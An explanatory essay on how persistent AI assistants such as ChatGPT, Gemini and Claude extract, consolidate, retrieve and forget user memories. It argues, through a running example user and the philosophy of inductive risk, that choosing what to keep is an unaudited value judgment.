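# Memory curation in persistent AI assistants as an unaudited value judgment

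## How an assistant's long-term memory works

A persistent assistant is an AI assistant that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all do this. Each has a memory store, which holds everything the assistant keeps about a user outside the current conversation, such as that she is vegetarian or that her project deadline moved to September. Users can add to the store, but software writes most of it. Software also condenses the store, looks things up in it and removes things from it. Memory curation is the whole set of choices involved in these steps.

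Much of memory curation looks like housekeeping. A stronger claim is that its choices are value judgments, which facts alone can't settle because they depend on how much different outcomes matter. On this view, the choices can depart from the user's interests, and almost nobody outside the companies that build the assistants checks them. Whether this is right depends partly on what the software does, which is simpler than the word "memory" suggests.

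### Why the model needs a store

An assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned to continue whatever text it receives by training on an enormous amount of text. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A user who opens a new chat therefore gets the same model as everyone else, with no trace of what she told it yesterday. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude in this condition "stateless".

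Within a single conversation, the assistant seems to remember because the software resends the earlier messages to the model each time the user writes. For the model to use anything from a past conversation, the software must include that as text too. Engineers call the text sent to the model the context.

Assistants don't put every past conversation into the context because its length is limited, longer text costs more to process, and old text can mislead. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced ChatGPT's present memory system, names staleness, correctness and scale as the problems the company met when applying memory to hundreds of millions of users over several years. So the assistants keep a much shorter record, often with a way to search old chats as well, and something has to determine what that record contains.

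An invented user will make the steps easier to follow. Ana has talked to the same assistant for a year, and among a great many other things it has had the following from her:

1. She asks for short answers in almost every chat.
2. She once said that her brother's death made her leave nursing.
3. She believes that a supplement can replace her blood-pressure drug, and the assistant corrected her.
4. For two weeks she wanted to quit her job, then never mentioned it again.
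5. She once said that she used to drink heavily.

### From conversation to memory in five steps

The first step, *extraction*, turns a conversation into short statements for the memory store. The user can ask the assistant to remember something ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), but the model can also pick out details without being asked, either during the chat or in the background afterwards. ChatGPT can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

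At this point, the assistant has to choose which remarks to store as statements and how to word them. Almost any selection rule (the instructions, scores or trained behavior that determine what the assistant keeps and retrieves) would keep Ana's wish for short answers. She mentioned her brother only once, in passing, so a rule that requires repetition or the word "remember" would drop that remark. The same conversation about the supplement could produce "Takes a supplement for blood pressure", "believes a supplement can replace her medication" or "believed this until corrected". These statements would lead to quite different answers six months later, and the first may be false, since Ana has only said what she believes.

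Statements pile up, repeat one another and go out of date. *Consolidation* merges, rewrites or summarizes them, often in the background. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The software has to choose which details to keep when it merges statements and which version to use when two conflict.

In the Singapore case, the assistant can update the memory mostly from the date. The memory about Ana's job is harder to update because she never said whether she still wanted to leave. The assistant might keep describing her as about to quit, put the episode in the past tense, or drop it altogether. Two weeks of complaints followed by silence fit any of these, since she may have accepted the job or just got tired of talking about it. Compression can also change what a statement means. "Left nursing after her brother's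 death" is easily shortened to "former nurse", which is accurate but omits why she left, the part a friend would remember.

*Storage* is largely a technical step, but someone still has to choose the form of the record and its boundaries. A list keeps facts separate, while a prose profile connects them, so that a bereavement and a career change read as one story. Boundaries determine which conversations can draw on which memories. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project (a workspace for related chats), and ChatGPT offers a similar setting. The language of a memory may also change when it is stored. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, written for the technology site Android Authority, Ellis (2026) described telling Gemini in Afrikaans about two cats and finding the fact in English in the assistant's summary.

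The next step is *retrieval*, which means choosing which stored statements the model sees when it answers. One approach is to supply a general summary at the start of every new conversation, and another is to search when a question seems to call for it. Claude searches past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages related to the request and adds them to the context. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, so it does not search the user's history every time. Google says Gemini analyses the prompt alongside the user's context.

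Retrieval depends on what counts as relevant. Suppose Ana asks which wine to serve at a dinner party. Her old remark about drinking is plainly related, but it is less clear whether the model should see it. She may be glad of a tactful answer, or dismayed that a single sentence from last winter is affecting an answer about dinner. Retrieval can also affect steps the user does not look at. For example, ChatGPT may use remembered details such as location or diet to word a web search.

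The last step, *forgetting*, happens in several ways. One is deletion by age. Google deletes Gemini chat activity after 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 or 36 months or turn deletion off. This rule applies to the activity log, which is separate from the memory summary. Details can also be lost during consolidation, when a rewrite leaves them out. Finally, a statement can stay in the store for years without affecting any answer if retrieval never selects it.

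In Claude's current system, a memory stays until the user deletes it, even if she has already deleted the chat that produced it. Anthropic's older system removed deleted conversations from its summary. So the designer has to choose how long to keep a statement and whether to delete it when its source is deleted. Ana's wish for short answers might be worth keeping longer than her two weeks of wanting to quit, but a single retention period would keep both for the same length of time.

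Real products combine these steps. One background process may extract and consolidate memories in a single pass, and rewriting them may be the only form of forgetting.

### ChatGPT, from a list to a profile

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. According to the company's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask the assistant to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one example, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. OpenAI said it was steering the assistant away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to.

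The feature launched in April 2024 as "saved memories", and free users had it by September. It kept a list of individual facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and relied on strong cues to do so. OpenAI later said that, as a result, anything not written down was lost and much of what was saved became outdated. The list would probably have included Ana's wish for short answers, but it might well have left out her brother.

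On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers. The feature used the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that turns the chat history into a current picture of the user. Dreaming did not need an explicit request, so it could also remember things that came up naturally in conversation. ChatGPT kept the saved list as well, and OpenAI has since written that this early version of dreaming was never sufficient alone. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025, which covered recent conversations and gave only short-term continuity.

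The present system dates from 4 June 2026, when Bonifacic (2026) reported its release in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. It uses a rebuilt version of dreaming, which scored higher than both earlier systems in OpenAI's own tests. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that a coherent prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, has replaced the bulleted list. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI was also doubling the storage capacity. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its earlier level, which made it practical to plan the same kind of memory for them. The rollout began with Plus and Pro users in the United States.

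The new system added a memory summary page, where users can read and correct an overview of what ChatGPT knows about them. According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or derived from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Ana therefore sees only a further selection from her record, and if the page doesn't mention her drinking, she cannot conclude that the assistant has forgotten it.

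OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* up to 30 October 2026 list adjustments around this system but no replacement for it. Since August, users have been able to change whether an existing project shares memory with their other chats, and to start a temporary chat that uses their memories without adding new ones. Computer History, an optional feature for Mac computers, lets ChatGPT refer to a record of what the user does in selected apps and websites, so the assistant can now draw on things the user has done but never told it about. Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can also return to the old list of saved memories.

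### How Gemini and Claude differ

Gemini's long-term memory started with retrieval of past chats, which Google added in February 2025. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, presented this as a way to avoid starting over or searching for an old thread. That August, 9to5Google (2025) reported a new "Personal context" setting, on by default, that let Gemini use past chats to personalize its answers. Details that users deliberately typed in were kept separately, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the steps for adding them.

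Gemini differs from other assistants mainly in how much data it can use from outside the chat. According to Google's *Make the switch*, its answers can include insights from Gmail, Photos and Search history if the user grants access. Such an assistant could learn about Ana's blood-pressure drug from her pharmacy receipts before she mentioned it. The same announcement introduced a way to import memories from a rival assistant. The user asks that assistant to summarize her preferences and pastes the result into Gemini, so Gemini's record of her begins with what another company's assistant selected.

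For a long time users had no single place to see what an assistant remembered about them. Google began rolling out a Memory summary in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, describes a page that sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge and Ellis both opened it on free accounts elsewhere. Ellis notes that the summary can start sparse and grow over several days of use.

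Within three months of each other, OpenAI replaced separate memory entries with a continuous profile, and Anthropic replaced a single synthesis with separate entries. Claude's older memory software summarized the user's chats into that synthesis and updated it every 24 hours. The new system, which McNeal (2026) reported on 25 August 2026 in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*, writes to memory during the conversation. Anthropic describes the new memory in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* as a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can open and edit. Claude's chats now also share their memory with Cowork, a version of the assistant that carries out longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud.

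The scope of Claude's memory widened at the same time. Anthropic described the older memory as focused on work. The new one also covers the people and places in a user's life. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs or politics. Users can allow it to store these, but a few topics, including criminal history and immigration status, remain excluded.

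Under these defaults, Claude should leave out Ana's belief about the supplement and her past drinking unless she changes the setting, because both concern her health. Ellis found that Gemini's summary can include health information, and OpenAI now warns users that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if they share it. It is less clear whether Claude should leave out her brother's death, because Anthropic's list ends with "other similar areas", which might or might not include bereavement.

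Changing the setting also wouldn't add what she has already said to Claude's memory. Claude would save sensitive topics only from then on, so the drinking would enter its memory only if she brought it up again. But the original chat would still exist, and on a paid plan she could ask Claude to search for it.

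## Why choosing what to keep is a value judgment

Ana once told her assistant that she used to drink heavily. By default, Claude would leave this out of its memory, while ChatGPT might keep it. The two companies could agree on every fact, and even make identical forecasts of Ana's future conversations, yet still disagree about how bad it would be to bring up her drinking at the wrong moment and how good it would be to remember it at the right one. A decision that depends on weighing such harms and benefits is a *value judgment*.

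A prediction, such as that Ana will mention alcohol again this year, differs from a value judgment because events can show it to be right or wrong. A preference is a fact about a person, and software can record that Ana likes short answers without anyone deciding how far to honor the wish. A mistake is a failure by a standard that people already accept, as when the assistant records Ana's belief about the supplement as something she does. A designer makes value judgments when deciding how to act on predictions and preferences, and which mistakes to guard against most. The designer may not notice making one, for example when copying a cutoff from an earlier product, even though the cutoff affects what Ana's assistant remembers.

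The argument that memory curation contains value judgments has three premises:

1. An assistant can't avoid selecting from what a user has told it.
2. A selection rule that makes one kind of error rarer makes another kind more common.
3. Evidence can show how likely each error is, but not how much it matters.

If these claims are true, anyone who adopts a selection rule also adopts some view of how the errors compare, and that view is a value judgment even if nobody wrote it down.

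### Keeping everything still leaves a selection

An engineer might object that storage is cheap, so a system can keep every word and has nothing to select. Many systems come close to this. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that they often avoid deleting memories outright when the cost of storage isn't pressing.

Even if an assistant stored everything, its retrieval system would have to choose which stored sentences reach the model. Early memory systems kept the raw dialogue, which *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls impractical. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) adds that an ever-growing store holds sensitive details for longer than anyone needs them. Models that can read longer texts ease the pressure to be selective, but they don't settle what Alqithami calls the "normative question" of what an assistant ought to retain and for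 how long.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. When a question arrives, the system must act on only the question and one of a fixed number of memory states, however large its archive is. People have a similar problem with their own photos and email. Mukk, Cremona and Setzer, writing for Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, call the idea that saving is the same as remembering a "design fiction", since search works badly for things the owner has forgotten having.

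If an assistant keeps everything, it may later find a statement that retrieval misses today, whereas deletion is final. But *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. Some worried about where the information might resurface, while others disliked the mere fact that it still existed, which better retrieval can't fix. A policy of never deleting anything treats losing a detail as worse than this discomfort, for every user and every detail, so it is also a selection rule based on a fairly strong value judgment.

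### Two kinds of error

The rest of the argument comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gave the argument its best-known form. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone sensible would demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

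*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) explains that a stricter statistical test produces fewer false positives, where the scientist sees an effect that isn't there, but more false negatives, where the scientist misses a real one. For any given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A better experiment can reduce both, but it costs money. At the time, a two-year cancer study on just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

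Douglas also found the trade-off well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides twice, and the tumor counts changed each time. In the second review, in 1990, seven experts couldn't agree and decided by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may expose the public to it, while calling every doubtful growth cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation. Douglas notes that the same problem arises when scientists decide whether to keep data or discard it as unreliable.

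When an assistant chooses what to remember, it can keep something that does harm or drop something that would have helped. If it stores only what Ana repeats, it will lose the fact that her brother died. Storing whatever sounds personal will preserve that fact, but also the drinking and the two weeks when she wanted to quit her job.

Rules for forgetting have the same difficulty. The survey of agent memory points out that deleting rarely used entries can remove knowledge that is seldom needed but essential when it is. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes a memory component called Ombre Brain in which memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. Such a component may lose a detail the user wanted to keep and preserve an intense moment she would rather forget.

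Recalling too much does measurable harm. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for over-personalization, which includes bringing a user's memories into unrelated questions, repeating them, and using them to flatter. With the model GPT-4o-mini, an assistant without memory scored 83.1, where higher is better. Simple retrieval lowered the score to 56.0, and a more elaborate system called MemU lowered it to 40.5. Across the models tested, adding memory lowered scores by between 26.2% and 61.1%, and the more sophisticated systems tended to do worse. An assistant with no memory has little chance to over-personalize, so it was bound to score well, and the test doesn't measure whatever benefits memory would have added.

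In and colleagues tried a software gate that skips conversations the user won't need again. A perfect gate preserved substantially more of what mattered within the same budget, but the gates they could build brought only small gains. As with the rats, a better instrument would reduce both errors, but until someone builds it, designers have to choose which error they would rather make.

### Who does the valuing

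Evidence can provide good estimates of how likely a memory is to be needed. The psychology study *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* examined newspaper text, parents' speech and email, and found that the chance of needing an item can be predicted from how often, how recently and in what pattern it has come up before. A company with millions of users could estimate much more from its records, including how often people who once mentioned heavy drinking later ask a question to which it is relevant. But it can't learn from those records how much a good or bad use of the remark would matter. In Douglas's terms, choosing what to keep requires both evidence to estimate the size of the risk and values to judge how serious it is.

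In a famous reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. A physician must decide whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a monkey. A single verdict of good or bad can't suit both. On Jeffrey's view, the scientist should give them the same probability and let each decide based on what is at stake.

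Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which brings the problem back. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He admitted others, such as the fact that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. Douglas's more practical reply is that by the time a probability reaches the physician, scientists have already chosen methods and classified doubtful cases, and the physician can't see those choices.

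The debate continues. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning was flawed but offers a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, also concede that some versions of the argument fail, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve.

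Memory curation involves value judgments even if Jeffrey is right about science, because he never claimed that *acting* on a probability is free of values. The physician and the veterinarian both need to know what they stand to gain and lose when they act on one. Writing a statement into memory and putting it in front of the model are both actions. The same software makes the estimate and acts on it, with no separate physician to receive the estimate.

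Jeffrey's example suggests a better design, which is to keep the remark and wait until retrieval to decide whether to use it. Ana's drinking matters differently when she asks about medicine than when she asks about wine, much as the vaccine matters differently for a child than for a monkey. At retrieval, the system has more information about what is at stake. It still has to decide, though, and it often can't leave the decision to Ana, because asking whether she wants her drinking taken into account already brings it up.

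### What Ana's remark is worth

Suppose the company has studied many users like Ana. It estimates that over the next year, recalling the remark will help her with probability 0.02 and hurt her with probability 0.10. It might help if she asks about a medicine that is risky for people who have drunk heavily. It might hurt if it turns a question about dinner-party wine into a lecture, or appears on her screen while a colleague is looking. Call the benefit *b* and the harm *c*, measured on the same scale. The expected gain from keeping the remark is

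0.02*b* − 0.10*c*

The expected gain is positive only if *b* is more than five times *c*. Two people can agree on every number in the usage data and still disagree about whether to keep the remark. Someone who thinks one timely warning is worth twenty awkward moments will set *b* at 20*c*, get an expected gain of 0.3*c*, and keep it. Someone who thinks a warning is worth three will get an expected loss of 0.04*c* and drop it.

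Better data would change the threshold. If the chance of harm turned out to be 0.04, the benefit would only need to exceed twice the harm. In general, keeping the remark is worthwhile when *b*/*c* is greater than the probability of harm divided by the probability of help. Usage data can establish the ratio of probabilities but not *b*/*c*, however many users the company studies.

The company could ask people how they would compare the two outcomes, but their answers would differ, and even Ana's might change after a bad dinner party. Someone would still have to decide whether to go by the average, and what to do about the few users for whom exposure would be a disaster. Surveys collect evidence about people's values, but turning that evidence into a rule for everyone takes a further judgment.

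Often the ratio of harm to benefit hardly matters. If remembering that Ana likes short answers helps with probability 0.9 and hurts with probability 0.01, the assistant should remember it unless the harm is more than 90 times the benefit, and few people would disagree. Douglas similarly concedes that in science, values matter little when error is extremely unlikely or affects nothing outside the research. So value judgments may matter little in much of memory curation. They matter more for entries like the one about drinking, where remembering rarely helps, harm is plausible, and reasonable people would weigh the two differently.

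A designer might refuse to trade the two off at all. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose scoring deployed assistants by subtracting the expected loss from failures from the value delivered, much like the sum above. The designer leaves severe harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, out of the sum and caps their probability instead. If exposing Ana's drinking counts as severe and the cap is 0.05, the assistant must drop the remark however large the benefit. Claude's default exclusion of health information is similar.

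Caps avoid putting a price on humiliation, but someone still has to decide which harms to cap and at what level. Abbas and colleagues say that these choices "remain value judgments", as does the rate for converting costs into benefits. They warn that the operator's point of view tends to become the default, so a harm to the user may count only for what it costs the company. They also note that any system that answers selectively has a threshold, even if it is hidden in a prompt or a business rule.

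### Whether usefulness is neutral

Many engineers would say that this overcomplicates a simple matter, because the assistant should keep what will be useful, and usefulness can be tested.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* states this idea most precisely. For a given question, each possible answer earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the user's history. An answer's shortfall is the difference between its reward and that of the best answer for that history. The paper's main theorem is that a system can treat several histories as the same, with a loss of at most ε, exactly when some single answer has a shortfall of at most ε for all of them.

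Suppose there are two versions of Ana, one who made the remark about drinking and one who didn't. If she asks how to fix a spreadsheet, the same answer works for both, so the system can safely ignore the difference. If she asks how to unwind after a terrible day, suggesting a glass of wine may be fine for one and poor for the other, so forgetting the remark could lead to a bad suggestion. A system based on this idea recovered 83% of the evidence needed for answers on LoCoMo, a test built from long conversations, compared with 66% for retrieval by similarity of description.

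This is a real advance in how to forget, once someone has defined a good answer. The theorem takes the rewards as given. Someone must still decide whether an answer that protects Ana's health but embarrasses her in front of a guest deserves 0.9 or 0.4, which requires the same comparison between *b* and *c*. Someone must also choose ε, the loss that counts as small enough.

Usefulness also differs between people. An example from In and colleagues has two users, Alice, who is working on her cooking over many months and occasionally asks about travel, and Bob, who is planning a honeymoon and sometimes wants a recipe. A single rule for what to store will waste space on one of them and lose something the other needs. To test systems on this, the researchers created 20 synthetic users and had a language model infer from each user's lifestyle and goals which areas of life required memory. This is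 a sensible way to build a test, but it also means that the standard of usefulness was set before any system was tested.

Information can be useful to an assistant even when the user doesn't want it kept. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study had shared information with an AI because they needed help, then wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted these disclosures into 15 categories and argue that being useful at the time doesn't justify keeping information permanently. For example, someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are job-hunting while still employed. The study recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how common the wish is. But its categories include health, career-sensitive information, traumatic events and stigmatized activities, which cover everything Ana disclosed except her preference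 for short answers.

### Whether the choice is the user's own

Someone could accept that choosing what to keep is a value judgment but object that the values in Ana's memories may be her own if she can read, correct and delete them. This is partly right, since an entry that Ana wrote or knowingly left in place does reflect her choice.

Most entries don't begin that way, because software writes them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, found that reading the visible memory and asking the assistant general questions reveals only part of what is stored. Ana can't approve an entry she doesn't know about, so her failure to delete it doesn't mean she endorsed it.

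Letting users set rules in advance is more promising. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a system in which users choose categories to keep out of memory. Software checks each conversation and withholds any that match, but users can override it. In a trial with 15 people, participants found this clearer and more trustworthy than cleaning up memory afterwards. With such a rule, Ana could decide whether the assistant should remember her drinking, without working out a ratio.

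Even so, the researchers drew up the categories and switched all of them on by default. The software that detects sensitive topics also makes both kinds of error. Because FENCE withholds whole conversations, Ana could lose an ordinary detail, such as her new work schedule, if she mentioned drinking in the same chat.

Even when a user states a preference, someone else has to judge when it applies. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies how assistants apply stored preferences such as "keep it brief" to questions the user didn't have in mind when she stated them. In one experiment, two models answered questions that involved a choice between options. The models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when their memory was neutral, but did so in 80% to 95% of answers after the researchers planted a preference in it. Planting a preference imitates an attack, so these figures don't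 measure how often an ordinary user's preferences have the same effect.

Ana asked for short answers while getting help with emails, and she has never said whether she also wants them for medical questions. If she asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure drug, a short answer might leave out the warning she most needs.

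## The rules that decide what is kept: instructions, scores and training rewards

An assistant can't ask Ana about every case, so its designers need a selection rule that settles most cases in advance. The three main methods are to write instructions for the model that extracts memories, to score each memory and use the highest-scoring ones, and to train a model by rewarding choices that lead to good answers. Many systems combine these methods. The clearest examples come from research papers and open-source software, where developers publish their prompts and formulas.

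### Instructions about what to save

An extraction prompt is the text that directs a language model to pull memories out of a conversation. The prompt for PRISM-Memory, an openly released extraction model, instructs the model to extract up to five standalone facts from each turn of a conversation and to "Skip greetings, filler, and questions." But people often reveal things about themselves in questions. If Ana asks whether a cold medicine will interfere with her blood-pressure drug, a model that follows the instruction literally will skip the one sentence showing that she takes the drug.

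MenteDB, a memory database, takes the opposite approach. Its prompt asks for every factual detail, however minor, and not only the "important" ones. A comment in the code calls this prompt the most critical part of the extraction software, because it determines what the system remembers and discards.

The person who writes the instructions often works for neither the user nor the company that made the model. Mem0, for example, supplies memory software to developers of AI applications. Its *Custom instructions* explains how a developer can list the facts to record, so that a shop's assistant, say, keeps order numbers and ignores casual chat. If Ana mentioned her brother while asking about a refund, that assistant would not store the remark, and she would probably be glad. The same page advises developers to spot-check the stored memories for drift, which leaves the checking to the people who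 wrote the rule.

Instructions also determine whose statements can be stored. MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory* quotes a Mem0 prompt that tells the model it will be penalized if it takes facts from the assistant's messages. The rule is sensible, because an assistant's restaurant recommendation doesn't show that the user loves the restaurant. But Ana's belief that a supplement can replace her drug is in her own message and the correction is in the assistant's, so a model that obeys the prompt will store the belief without the correction.

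### What to do when information changes

A new fact may repeat, extend or contradict something already in the store. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described how the company's original software handled this. After each exchange, a language model received the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary, and extracted the memories it judged "salient". For each one, the software looked up the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chose one of four operations:

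- *Add* the fact if the store has nothing equivalent.
- *Update* an existing memory if the fact adds to it.
- *Delete* an existing memory if the fact contradicts it.
- Do nothing (*no-operation*) if the store already covers the fact or the fact is irrelevant.

Deleting whatever a new statement contradicts favors a person's latest statement over everything they said before. It also depends on the model recognizing contradictions correctly. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases in which a model using these operations saw a contradiction where there was none. In the first, a man called Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy and later adopted another named Scout. The model treated the second adoption as a correction and deleted the memory of Buddy. In the second, a woman called Joanna said she was allergic to turtles, and the model deleted the memory that she found them peaceful,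 although both could be true.

In April 2026 Mem0 stopped updating and deleting stored memories and began only adding new ones. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key details and that deletion sometimes removed information that would matter later. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new software keeps both cities, so it can still make sense of "your old neighborhood". It also gives the assistant's own statements equal weight, so the correction about the supplement could now be stored beside Ana's belief. On LongMemEval, a test of memory across many sessions, the score for recalling what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2.

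Mem0 now selects memories at retrieval. According to *Platform*, its guide for developers switching to the new version, ranking has replaced deletion, and a search by default returns ten memories and ignores any that score below 0.1. Another feature moves recently used memories up the ranking and idle ones down, without removing any.

When an assistant keeps both sides of a contradiction, it still has to work out which to believe. On BEAM, a test with conversation histories of up to ten million tokens (word fragments), the new software scored 64.1 overall at one million tokens but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest score in any category. If Ana's store held both "wants to quit her job" and "enjoys her job", the assistant could easily pick the wrong one. A remark the user would rather forget also stays in the store unless someone removes it or sets an expiry date.

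### A scoring formula from 2023

A score turns the choice into arithmetic. The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which described a simulated town whose characters were run by a language model. Each character had a list of everything it had observed, from a conversation about chemistry to an empty refrigerator. Before a character acted, the software scored every memory on the list and showed the model the top ones that fitted in its context:

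score = recency + importance + relevance

*Recency* starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. *Relevance* measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. *Importance* is a language model's rating of how poignant the memory is, given once, when the memory enters the list. The scale in the prompt runs from 1, for brushing one's teeth, to 10, for a breakup. The model rated cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. The software rescales all three numbers to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally.

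Rating memories by poignancy suits a simulation whose characters are meant to behave like people. It suits an assistant less well, because a fact such as a penicillin allergy can be important without being poignant. The simulation also used the ratings to decide when a character should reflect. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the software prompted the model to draw general conclusions about the character's life and stored them as new memories. Emotional events therefore shaped the character's view of itself as well as what it recalled.

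Suppose an assistant applied this formula to two of Ana's memories. Her remark about her brother has an importance of 9 and is 60 days old. Her wish for short answers has an importance of 2 and is one day old. Neither has come up since, and both have a relevance of 0.5 to her current question. For simplicity, this example rescales the importance ratings using the fixed 1-to-10 range, whereas the original software used the lowest and highest values among the stored memories. The two totals below differ only in whether the decay of 0.995 applies per hour or per day.

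| | Her brother's death | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, rescaled | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Relevance | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Recency, decay per hour | 0.001 | 0.887 |
| **Total, decay per hour** | **1.39** | **1.50** |
| Recency, decay per day | 0.740 | 0.995 |
| **Total, decay per day** | **2.13** | **1.61** |

With hourly decay, a memory loses half its recency in under six days, and the wish for short answers ranks first. With daily decay, that takes about four and a half months, and the memory of the brother ranks first by a wide margin. Hourly decay made sense in a game whose story unfolded over days. A programmer who borrowed the formula for an assistant that people use for years might keep the hours or switch to days without considering how the choice affects memories of grief.

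The ranking is just as sensitive to the weights. With hourly decay, raising the weight on importance from 1 to 1.14 is enough to tie the memory about her brother with the one about short answers. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so using a memory once makes the software more likely to use it again. One mention of her brother in an answer would restore that memory's recency to 1, and it would outrank the memory about short answers for the next few days, even with hourly decay.

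Researchers still use this kind of score in simulations, as in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026). In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) objects that the 2023 importance rating never changes, however useful the memory proves. Other systems have changed the criteria. Simsek describes one, A-MAC, that scores each memory before storing it. The score depends on the memory's likely usefulness, its certainty, how much it differs from what is already stored, its recency and the type of information it contains.

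Extra factors can bring in other people's interests. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a project at the telecoms company China Mobile, lets memories fade with time but adjusts for how often the system uses them, user feedback, emotional intensity and security. The researchers tested it on records from the company's marketing and service assistant. The system removed all the content they classed as hazardous and kept more than 70% of what they call "high-value business content". "High-value" here means valuable to the business, and a customer might have chosen to keep different records.

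### Rewards from later questions

Yan and colleagues argue that memory control "should be learned rather than scripted". They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that actions that earn higher rewards become more likely. In Memory-R1, one model chooses among Mem0's four operations. A second model answers a question using the resulting memory, and the first model earns a reward only if the answer exactly matches a reference answer.

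Training used just 152 questions with their answers. Afterwards, the model made a single update that named both dogs. The training questions came from LoCoMo, a test of long conversations. On that test, with another language model grading the answers, Memory-R1 scored 62.7 and the 2025 version of Mem0 scored 45.7. Both systems used the same small Llama model.

This model was not told which facts matter, but somebody had to write the questions used to reward it. They come from LoCoMo, which consists of ten long conversations in which two people discuss their daily lives, with about 200 questions on each. The grading instructions that Chhikara and colleagues used give a typical example, in which the question is what someone got on their last trip to Hawaii and the answer is a shell necklace. A memory that doesn't help answer any question earns no reward, so training does little to make the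 model keep it.

The reward also leaves out most of the harm a memory can do. If a test question asked whether Ana used to drink, keeping the remark would increase the reward. The assistant would lose no reward for mentioning it when she asks about wine for her guests. In the earlier sum, training counts the benefit *b* on the occasions the question writers thought of and sets the harm *c* to zero unless the extra memory leads to a wrong answer.

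Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model with a language model's grade as the reward instead of an exact match, and its answers became longer. Asked whether John and James had studied together, the model trained on exact matches answered "Yes", while the model trained on grades added an explanation about an online programming group. The grader scored the longer answers higher, at 63.6 against 57.5, but their wording overlapped less with the reference answers. The researchers chose the exact-match reward, partly to keep answer length comparable with other systems.

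It is also hard to tell which choice deserves the reward. A system may add, update and delete memories hundreds of times over about 500 turns of conversation before a question shows whether any of it helped. *Mem-T* (Yue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the model try many different searches for each question. It rewards each search step for the share of the relevant evidence it finds and for the quality of the answers it leads to, then passes credit back to the step that wrote each memory.

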